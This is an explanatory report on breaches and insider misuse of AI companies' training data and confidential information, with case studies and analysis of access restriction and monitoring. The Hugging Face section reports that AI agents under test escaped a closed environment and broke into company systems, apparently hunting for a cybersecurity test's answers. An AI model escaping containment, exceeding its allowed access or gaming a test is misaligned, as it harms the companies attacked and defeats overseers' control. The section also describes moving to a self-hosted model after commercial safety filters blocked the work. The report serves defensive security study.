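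The thieves may have wanted access to AI models rather than training data. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators linked the first breach to a well-known criminal group that attacks companies for money. Fireworks described the breaches as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. A developer could therefore lose its data to someone who only wanted free computing.

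Afterwards, Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened access to its storage. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. At least some accounts evidently had more access than they needed, though Fireworks hasn't said whether the intruder used the extra access.

Uber, the coding company Cursor and the workspace-software company Notion then reported losses of their own.

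| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers misuse of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses a supplier's stolen credentials to open Uber's data |
| 9 October | The supplier tells Uber, which cuts the connection; Fireworks publishes its first notice |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | An intruder puts a malicious extension on Cursor's marketplace |
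| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last intrusion attempt it has seen |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include customers' |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a fuller notice; Notion contacts affected customers |

All three companies' losses either happened or came to light after Fireworks discovered the first misuse, but David notes that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused them.

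### Uber

Uber set up a separate cloud storage area for a supplier and put images of driving licences in it. Uber hasn't named the supplier, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. It isn't known whether anyone used the images to train a model, but a developer might well share training data with a labelling company in the same way.

The intruder opened the storage with the supplier's credentials. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Uber's cloud security team managed the storage, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, so the supplier was not solely responsible for monitoring it.

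Uber learned of the theft only when the supplier told it on 9 October. Four days later, its investigators established that the intruder had accessed personal information (Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach*, 2026). The stolen data included names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber told the Texas authorities that the breach affected 149,346 people in the United States, according to a filing of 13 November cited in Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026).

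If Fireworks was the supplier, it had discovered the misuse of its credentials a day before the intruder opened Uber's storage. A warning on 6 October could have given Uber time to disable the supplier's access. Fireworks may not have known yet which customers were at risk, and companies are reluctant to alarm all their customers over an unconfirmed problem. But disabling a key for a day is a small disruption compared with notifying 150,000 people. A developer's contract could require suppliers to report any suspected theft of credentials within hours, before they know whose data it affects.

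Keeping the storage separate limited the damage, because the stolen credentials didn't work on Uber's other systems. Several other controls might have protected the licences. Uber could have accepted the credentials only from the supplier's network, although this wouldn't have stopped an intruder inside that network. An alert based on how many images the supplier normally opened in an hour might have caught the copying, unless the supplier routinely read all of them. Oversight Institute also suggests asking whether a supplier needs the original images or only the text extracted from them, and whether it has to keep them afterwards. If Uber had deleted each image once the supplier had finished with it, the intruder would have found only the most recent ones.

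### Cursor

Cursor's loss is the clearest case involving training data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, kept a storage bucket of "traces", records of what its AI agent did while working on users' code. It was allowed to train models on these traces because the users had not turned on the privacy setting. Cursor had issued Fireworks a read-only key to the bucket.

An intruder obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. The traces covered fewer than 0.05% of the users without the privacy setting. But a few traces contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, and the intruder used these to get into other software Cursor relied on. The intruder found archived source code, emails with customers and more credentials there, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

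The intruder then used one stolen credential to put malicious copies of Claude Code, a coding extension made by Anthropic, on the marketplace where Cursor's users download extensions. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Read-only access to old training data had in effect let the intruder send software to customers, although a permissions list for the bucket would have shown only that Fireworks could read some traces.

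Cursor says it detected the unauthorised activity through its own monitoring and then disabled the key. It gives no date, so it isn't clear how far the intruder had got by then. The company then cut off further routes as it found them, and shut down some features that turned out not to be at risk. Cursor also says that Fireworks exposed the key. That may well be right, but Cursor had an obvious interest in saying so.

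Masking would probably have changed the outcome most. If Cursor had masked passwords and keys in the traces before sharing them, the intruder would still have had some users' code but would have lost this route into Cursor's other systems. Users often paste keys into coding tools, so any developer that trains on such material should expect to find them. Automatic scanning misses some credentials, but those that expire quickly are useless to a thief who finds them in an old trace.

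The age of the traces also mattered, because Fireworks may have had no current task that required all of them in October 2026. Most dated from 2025, and Cursor describes the storage as being for "historical offline analysis". Cursor could have withdrawn the key when a task ended and reissued it for the next one. It has since extended its scanning for secrets to more of its internal data and restricted where suppliers' credentials work.

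### Notion

Notion sent data to Fireworks so that a model could sort conversations into categories, which helped Notion's customers see how their staff used AI. It also used Fireworks to run models inside its product. Notion's own systems weren't breached, so its monitoring had nothing to detect, and the company depended on Fireworks to find out what had happened.

Notion's understanding of the breach changed within a week, according to its timeline (Notion, 2026). On 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found contained only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customers' data might be involved. The final dataset, which Notion received on 8 November, included real transcripts of conversations with Notion's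 AI. Notion says the incident affected fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

In most of the affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which company they came from. The text itself can still identify someone. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password they had pasted into a conversation.

Deleting the stored data on 4 November protected it from later intrusions but couldn't affect copies already taken. Earlier deletion would have helped more, and Notion could have had Fireworks delete each transcript as soon as the model had categorised it, because the product needed only the result. If Notion had kept an exact record of the files it sent to Fireworks, it might also have suspected on 2 November that the breach exposed more than the test data.

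### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can publish models and datasets, and it also keeps private internal datasets. Its computers automatically process uploaded datasets, so a stranger can send a file to a machine inside the company's network.

In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's machines to run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The intruder was a set of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They had escaped from a closed environment and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

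Hugging Face's monitoring detected the break-in from a combination of security signals, which a language model sorts to separate the important ones from the daily noise. The company disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week", which probably means Monday at the earliest. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face doesn't say that an alert went unread over the weekend, but the change suggests that its weekend response was too slow.

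The investigators then had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions and separate those that had done real damage from decoys. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and find the affected credentials, which it says took hours instead of days.

The company first tried commercial AI models for this work, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another supplier. A developer investigating a breach of its training-data store would also need to keep its logs from other suppliers, since they may contain pieces of the data. It should probably choose and test a model for this purpose before it needs one.

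The intruder accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering could have harmed everyone who downloaded them. When Hugging Face published its account, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

Better isolation would have made the most difference. A computer that opens strangers' files should have no credentials that work elsewhere and no connection to internal systems it doesn't need. The intruder could then have taken over that machine but not got much further. Hugging Face closed the flaws that let uploaded datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. AI developers that download public datasets face the same risk, because their pipelines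 also open files that strangers wrote.

### Accidental exposures at Microsoft and Scale AI

Training data is sometimes exposed by accident. In 2023, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal data. The researchers had posted a link on GitHub to share models and training data for image recognition, but the link gave access to their entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

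Anyone who followed the link could also change or delete the files. An attacker could have altered the shared models, and everyone who later downloaded them would have received the altered versions. Microsoft said the account contained no customer data. There is no public evidence that an outsider other than Wiz copied the files, though Wiz pointed out that such links are hard to monitor.

The data was exposed for almost three years. Microsoft's own scans of public code had found the link, but the company had dismissed the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft disabled the link within two days of Wiz reporting it. The researchers could have avoided the exposure by sharing a read-only link to a single folder. They had set the link to expire in 2021 but later extended it to 2051.

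Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, which labels data for other companies, kept instructions for customers' projects in public Google Docs. The reporters could read thousands of pages about work for Google, Meta and xAI, including some marked confidential, without logging in. Other files listed contractors' names and email addresses, with notes on who was suspected of cheating. Anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, so a stranger could in principle have changed the instructions that raters followed.

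Reporters noticed the exposure, and their account does not indicate that Scale's monitoring had detected it. There was no evidence of theft, but someone can read a public document without leaving any sign that its owner would recognise. Scale stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly and said it would investigate.

Requiring contractors to log in would have prevented most of this exposure. Public links are tempting for a labelling company because its workforce changes constantly, and with a public link nobody has to update permissions when someone joins or leaves. Scale would also have needed a quick way to give new contractors access, or its managers might have emailed the files instead.

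### Valid credentials, suppliers and old copies

The intruders mostly used valid credentials. At Uber and Cursor, they had keys or logins intended for a supplier, and at Hugging Face they collected credentials after breaking in. Multifactor authentication doesn't protect a key that a program uses on its own, so a developer has to limit what the key can access, where it works and how long it stays valid.

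Suppliers appear in nearly all the cases, often several steps away from the data. Meta's information was at risk because hackers had tampered with a security scanner, which led them to a library that Mercor used. Restricting Meta's own staff would not have prevented this. Meta could only have limited the risk by sending Mercor less data, or by keeping the material on its own systems and letting contractors view it there. A count of the people who can reach a dataset should therefore include the supplier's staff and the supplier's own suppliers, even if the developer can only estimate their number.

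Old copies made several of the exposures worse. Cursor's traces were mostly from the previous year, and Microsoft's researchers probably didn't remember that their backups were in the same account as the files they were sharing. Deleting unneeded copies protects against every kind of intruder, including ones the company hasn't thought of, but somebody has to know the copies exist, which is one reason to keep an inventory.

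These cases also provide some evidence on whether intruders use access that nobody needed. Microsoft's link gave the public access to far more than the researchers meant to share, and Scale's documents were open to people with no connection to the work. Hugging Face's processing machine probably didn't need a route to so many internal systems, and Fireworks probably didn't need all of Cursor's old traces. At Uber, the supplier may have needed most of its access, so removing unused permissions might have changed little. It isn't clear which permissions mattered at Mercor. On balance, the cases support restricting access, but there are too few of them to estimate how much it helps.

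Monitoring has a more mixed record. Fireworks and Hugging Face detected intrusions fairly quickly and could start shutting them down, but in both cases the intruder had already reached data. Uber's alerts missed the theft, and Microsoft's scan found the problem but the company ignored the result.

### Breaches that nobody reports

Cases like these can't show how often a control works, because the public hardly ever hears about thefts that a control prevented. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of companies. Some may have lost nothing because their networks blocked the malicious code from sending keys out, but a company has little reason to announce that.

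These cases also leave out thefts that nobody detected. Uber learned of its breach only because its supplier told it, and the three hosting providers in the Dragos test didn't know that intruders were reading their customers' requests. Deliberate misuse by staff, which none of these cases involved, can be even harder to notice.

The law also affects which cases become public. American states require companies to notify people about stolen driving licences, so Uber had to file notices. A developer that loses a thousand purchased training tasks usually has no similar duty to disclose the loss, and it may prefer that competitors don't know. Personal data is therefore probably overrepresented among known breaches compared with expert-written tasks.

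The prominence of valid credentials in breach figures could be misleading, because those figures leave out failed attempts. Suppose that intruders make 100 attempts with stolen credentials and 900 by other means, and that existing defences stop 10% of the first group and 99% of the second. Intruders would then break in 90 times with stolen credentials and nine times by other means, so stolen credentials would account for 91% of breaches but only 10% of attempts. This would justify improving protection against stolen credentials, but not cutting spending on the defences that stopped 891 of the other 900 attempts.

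Hindsight also makes it easy to name a control that would have blocked the route an intruder took. But the intruder might have found another way in, and the same control would have slowed work at many companies that nobody attacked.

The LiteLLM attack could allow a fairer comparison because the same malicious code reached many companies at about the same time. Researchers could ask insurers or forensic firms which of those companies had limited outgoing connections before the attack, then compare how many companies with and without those limits lost data. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but it would include companies where the controls worked.

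## Misuse of access by employees and contractors

Employees and contractors can misuse data they already have access to. Companies seldom disclose this, so the public mostly learns of it from regulators, courts and former staff. The most detailed record concerns Ring, an American maker of video doorbells and home security cameras, whose staff watched customers' videos and also used them to develop algorithms.

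### Ring

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sued Ring in May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch and download any customer's recordings until July 2017, and could still watch them until that September.

Some of these employees and contractors needed some of the videos for their work. Labellers marked people and objects in them to train algorithms, and support agents looked at a customer's video to fix a fault. But an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could also watch videos of people in their bedrooms. The FTC described five cases of misuse.

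| Period | Alleged misuse | How Ring found out |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2017 | An employee watched thousands of videos from at least 81 women's cameras, often for an hour or more a day | A colleague reported him |
| January 2018 | An employee looked up a colleague by her email address and watched her videos | An employee's report |
| February 2018 | A contractor built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems to try to reach videos | An employee's report |
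| May 2018 | An employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband | An employee's report |
| March 2018 to September 2019 | An employee gave people cameras, secretly watched their videos and allegedly kept copies when he left | A whistleblower told Ring in August 2020 |

The supervisor who received the 2017 report initially told the woman who made it that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took it further only after noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls". When everyone is allowed to open every video, heavy viewing is easily mistaken for work. If engineers had needed to give a reason for opening each video, the man would have struggled to justify watching an hour of bedroom footage a day.

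Ring restricted access to customers' videos in steps. From September 2017, support agents needed the customer's consent to view a video. In February 2018, Ring began requiring engineers to have a business need for access. It also limited research to videos that customers had posted publicly in its Neighbors app and videos from staff, their friends and their families who had agreed in writing. From February 2019, most staff could open a private video only with the customer's consent.

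The research rule suggests that Ring could develop its products without most of the private videos. However, the complaint doesn't say whether the algorithms got worse, and public clips, presumably mostly from doorbells, would be poor training data for a nursery camera.

Misuse continued after Ring's early restrictions, but it's unclear whether they made it less common, because Ring had no basic measures to detect improper access before February 2019. The FTC concluded that the company has no idea how often it happened.

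Ring neither admitted nor denied these allegations, BTW Media notes, but it publicly disagreed with some of them, according to SafeWise's *What Amazon’s FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa*. The company settled in June 2023 for $5.8 million. The court order also requires a twenty-year privacy and security programme with access logs, independent assessments and yearly certification by an executive.

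The order that the FTC (2023) obtained also required Ring to delete "any models or algorithms" it had developed even partly from people's review and labelling of recordings from before March 2018. This requirement was probably a response to the missing consent more than to the snooping. Even so, having to delete a large model could cost an AI developer far more than $5.8 million.

### People who have to look

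Ring could have kept most of its staff away from the videos, but labellers have to look at the data to do their job. A driving system, for example, learns to recognise a child on a bicycle from images in which somebody has marked one. Software can now label many ordinary images, so people are probably left with the ones it gets wrong. These tend to be strange images, which are also the kind people most want to show their colleagues.

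Reuters reported in April 2023, citing nine former Tesla employees, that workers had shared recordings from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the car's owner lived.

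The evidence is limited because the former employees were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't obtain any of the images or establish how common the sharing was. Some other former employees said they had seen colleagues share recordings only to get help with work. A few said managers had cracked down on sharing in open channels, which may just have moved it to private ones.

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI for labelling, and workers in Venezuela had posted them in private groups on Facebook and other sites. The magazine obtained 15 of the more than two million images that iRobot had shared with Scale.

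iRobot said that the people in the pictures were employees and paid testers who had agreed in writing to the recording. Some testers later told the magazine that they hadn't realised people would look at the images. The workers' motives are also less clear than they seem, because they used these groups partly to ask each other how to label difficult objects. A labelling company that answers such questions quickly on its own system removes one reason to post a customer's bathroom on Facebook.

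More recent reports are mostly about how much labellers see. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's chatbots often came across users' names, phone numbers and selfies. In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that labellers in Nairobi had seen footage from Meta's camera glasses of people undressing and having sex. Software was supposed to blur faces, but the workers said it sometimes failed. The labellers in both cases could have passed the material on, but neither report was about them doing so.

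Several limits are still possible when a person has to look:

- A program can remove images of nudity or bathrooms before anyone sees them, unless the model needs them.
- The labeller can see only the part of the image that contains the object, without the location, the date or the owner's name.
- The system can choose the next image, so that nobody can search for a particular person or browse cameras named "Master Bedroom".
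- Each labeller can get a copy with a slightly different hidden mark, so that a leaked screenshot leads back to one person.

Cropping makes labelling harder, because a labeller often needs the surroundings to tell a toy on the floor from a pet. Watermarks may not survive if somebody photographs the screen with a phone. The most reliable limit is not to collect a recording at all, since nobody can then share it. Tesla used to receive recordings from some parked cars and, according to Reuters, later stopped.

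### An intern's sabotage at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company confirmed this in October, after rumours spread online that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. It called these figures greatly exaggerated and said its products and large language models were unaffected.

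In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. At $2 per processor per hour, that would pay for 1,000 processors for about 23 days. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the claim may include more than computing time.

How he did it remains unconfirmed. According to accounts in the Chinese press, he was unhappy with how his team shared computing power, and he hid code in a model file that colleagues loaded. If so, the weak point was permission to change a file that other people's jobs relied on. A shared dataset has the same weakness, because anyone who can edit it can affect the models that others train on it.

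Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and colleagues will look for a bug long before they suspect one another. An intern who changed the grades on a few thousand answers might be even harder to catch, since no run would crash and the model would be only slightly worse than expected.

### A hidden recorder and two thefts

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed the engineer on several dates near the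 room, which he was not authorized to use.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes further allegations. Before the recorder appeared, the engineer had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. On 5 October he entered the conference room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found his identity card and a similar device inside.

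OpenAI dismissed the employee accused of planting a bug and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). In November his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. He has not been convicted. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors were due to ask a court on 3 December to revoke his release (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

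Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That is probably true, but file permissions don't stop someone from bugging a meeting. Executives might discuss which data improved the last model and which tasks to buy next, and a listener could learn this without opening a dataset. Locking the meeting room and regularly searching it for devices would help more.

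The alleged questions about meeting rooms also show a limit of monitoring. New employees ask such questions every day, so an alert for them would be almost useless. The record of the questions became informative only after somebody found the recorder.

An engineer at Google moved confidential files about its AI technology to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors said that he copied the text into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's monitoring apparently looked for the original files leaving the network, and the PDFs were new files. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

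Two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials information about users, including critics of the Saudi government (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). Governments seeking this kind of information are likely to be interested in an AI developer's stored conversations too, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on Twitter.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the other OpenAI case, at about the same time, the company dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That case involves a dispute about what counts as misuse, whereas everyone in the recorder case agrees that hiding a microphone in a meeting room would be misuse.

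OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it hasn't published the specifics.

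The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the accounts that they posted with it:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
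- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, she said, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it didn't do.
- Balesni worked on commitments across companies to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

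By Wang's account, her standing access to the mailbox continued after the recruiting it was meant for had ended. OpenAI has a reasonable complaint if she opened the mailbox after that point, even though it had left the permission in place. If she opened it only for recruiting, she did what the company had asked. The mail system's log might show which happened, but OpenAI controls it. A permission that expired automatically would have protected both the executive and Wang.

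Korbak's case is harder, because a company's contact for an auditor has to share confidential information. Whether he had a duty to send a particular document or no right to send it would depend on what OpenAI had agreed to show METR, who could authorise the transfer, and what they had said. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

OpenAI wrote the policies, held the evidence, carried out the investigation, decided the outcome and announced it. Most employers do the same, because they know best which information would help a competitor and often can't publish the details of a violation without exposing the information again. A developer also couldn't keep information confidential if each employee decided what outsiders should see.

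A company isn't a neutral judge of misuse when the information concerns its own failures. Suppose a developer has trained a model on medical records it had no right to use. Most people would want an employee to show the evidence to an auditor, but by the company's definition she would be exfiltrating data.

Restricting access makes this conflict worse. Cutting the number of people who can open a dataset from 400 to 12, for example, leaves only 12 who might notice the medical records, and makes a whistleblower among them as easy to trace as a thief.

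US federal trade-secret law allows an employee to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. Neither law clearly covers an employee who sends documents to a private auditor such as METR. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their letter has no legal force.

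A developer could avoid much of the problem by giving auditors their own accounts. The company and the auditor would agree in writing on which files the accounts can open, and the log would show what the auditor read. Employees would no longer have to guess which documents they may pass on. This works only if the agreement grants generous access. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much less access, and a company could restrict auditors just as much, but less visibly, by limiting their accounts to harmless files.

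When an employer accuses someone of mishandling information, it could also give its reasons in writing and let a person outside the management chain, such as a board committee member, see the logs. This would slow down dismissals but needn't delay protecting the information, because the company can suspend the person's access on the first day and settle the dispute afterwards.

### Where restriction would have worked

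The cases differ in whether the person needed the access they misused.

| Case | Restriction | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, videos of 81 women | Would have prevented it, unless his work required those videos | Would have caught it within days |
| Ring, information for an ex-husband | Would have helped only if the employee had no reason to see the recordings | Would show who opened them, but not a phone call |
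| Tesla, recordings in chats | Could have hidden locations, but not the images | Could have found images in internal chats |
| iRobot, images on Facebook | Could have removed the worst images first | Could have traced marked copies afterwards |
| ByteDance, sabotage | Would probably have prevented it if he couldn't change shared files alone | Could have shown who changed what |
| OpenAI, alleged recording | A locked room might have prevented it | Cameras helped identify a suspect after staff found the device |
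| OpenAI, executive's mailbox | An expiry date would have prevented the dispute | The log might settle it |
| Google, copied files | Would have done little if he needed the files for his work | Was the main defence, and he evaded it for a time |
| Twitter, data on dissidents | Would have prevented any lookups that the employees' jobs didn't require | Could have flagged lookups with no work reason |

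Restricting access works best against people who are merely curious or who have more access than their job requires. Only monitoring could have caught the Tesla staff, whose work required them to see the material. The same is true of the Google engineer if he needed the files for his work. Neither restriction nor monitoring does much about what people remember or say aloud.

In the Ring cases, though, a person noticed the misuse every time. Reports by colleagues are therefore also a control, and perhaps the cheapest one, but they depend on people feeling safe to speak. The dismissed researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". If that is true, OpenAI may also hear less about real theft, because an employee who is nervous about raising one kind of concern will probably hesitate to raise others.

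### Whether to monitor staff

The main reason to monitor access is that some people can't be denied it. Labellers, support agents and engineers who debug data have to see some of it, and a company that doesn't watch how they use it is relying on luck, as Ring did. The hospital trial of warning emails suggests that monitoring can also change behaviour, at least among people who look out of curiosity. A complete log can help clear an employee whom a manager wrongly accuses of reading a colleague's conversations.

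Critics object that monitoring invades employees' own privacy. Software on a labeller's computer may take screenshots that include her bank balance or a message from her doctor. A company can avoid this by monitoring the data instead, using a log kept by the training-data store that records only which files she opened. Such a log wouldn't have revealed the Tesla chats, but a company could also scan its chat system for copies of customers' images without having anyone read the conversations. That seems a fair compromise on a system that belongs to the employer.

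A loss of trust is harder to address. Engineers who feel watched may stop opening data they should look at, and a model is more likely to have problems if nobody has looked at its training data. Explaining exactly what the company records should help, as should asking people for an explanation before accusing them, since the reviewer who opened 1,000 conversations in an hour may have been looking for a bug. Some discomfort will remain because the company is still monitoring its staff.

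Monitoring also gives managers a way to punish people for reasons unrelated to security. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees break some rule on handling information each year, mostly by sending a file home to finish working on it. If the company examines only ten people who have annoyed a manager, it will probably find that about three of them broke a rule. This would be unfair even though each finding was accurate. The best defence is to choose whom to examine by a fixed rule or at random, include executives, and apply the same penalty to the same violation. A company that did this could show an outsider that it treated a critic like any other employee.

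Finally, the monitors also need access to the data, and they could misuse it. An analyst who checks whether a reviewer read her ex-husband's conversations may have to read them too. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to look up partners or former partners.

A company can reduce the risk that the analysts who monitor access will misuse their own by showing them only file names and access times at first, requiring a colleague's approval before they open the contents, and having a different team review the log of the analysts' activity. The company still has to trust someone, but it can choose a handful of people more carefully than several thousand. A developer that cuts a dataset's readers from 400 to 40 and then hires five analysts who can open it should count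 45 readers.
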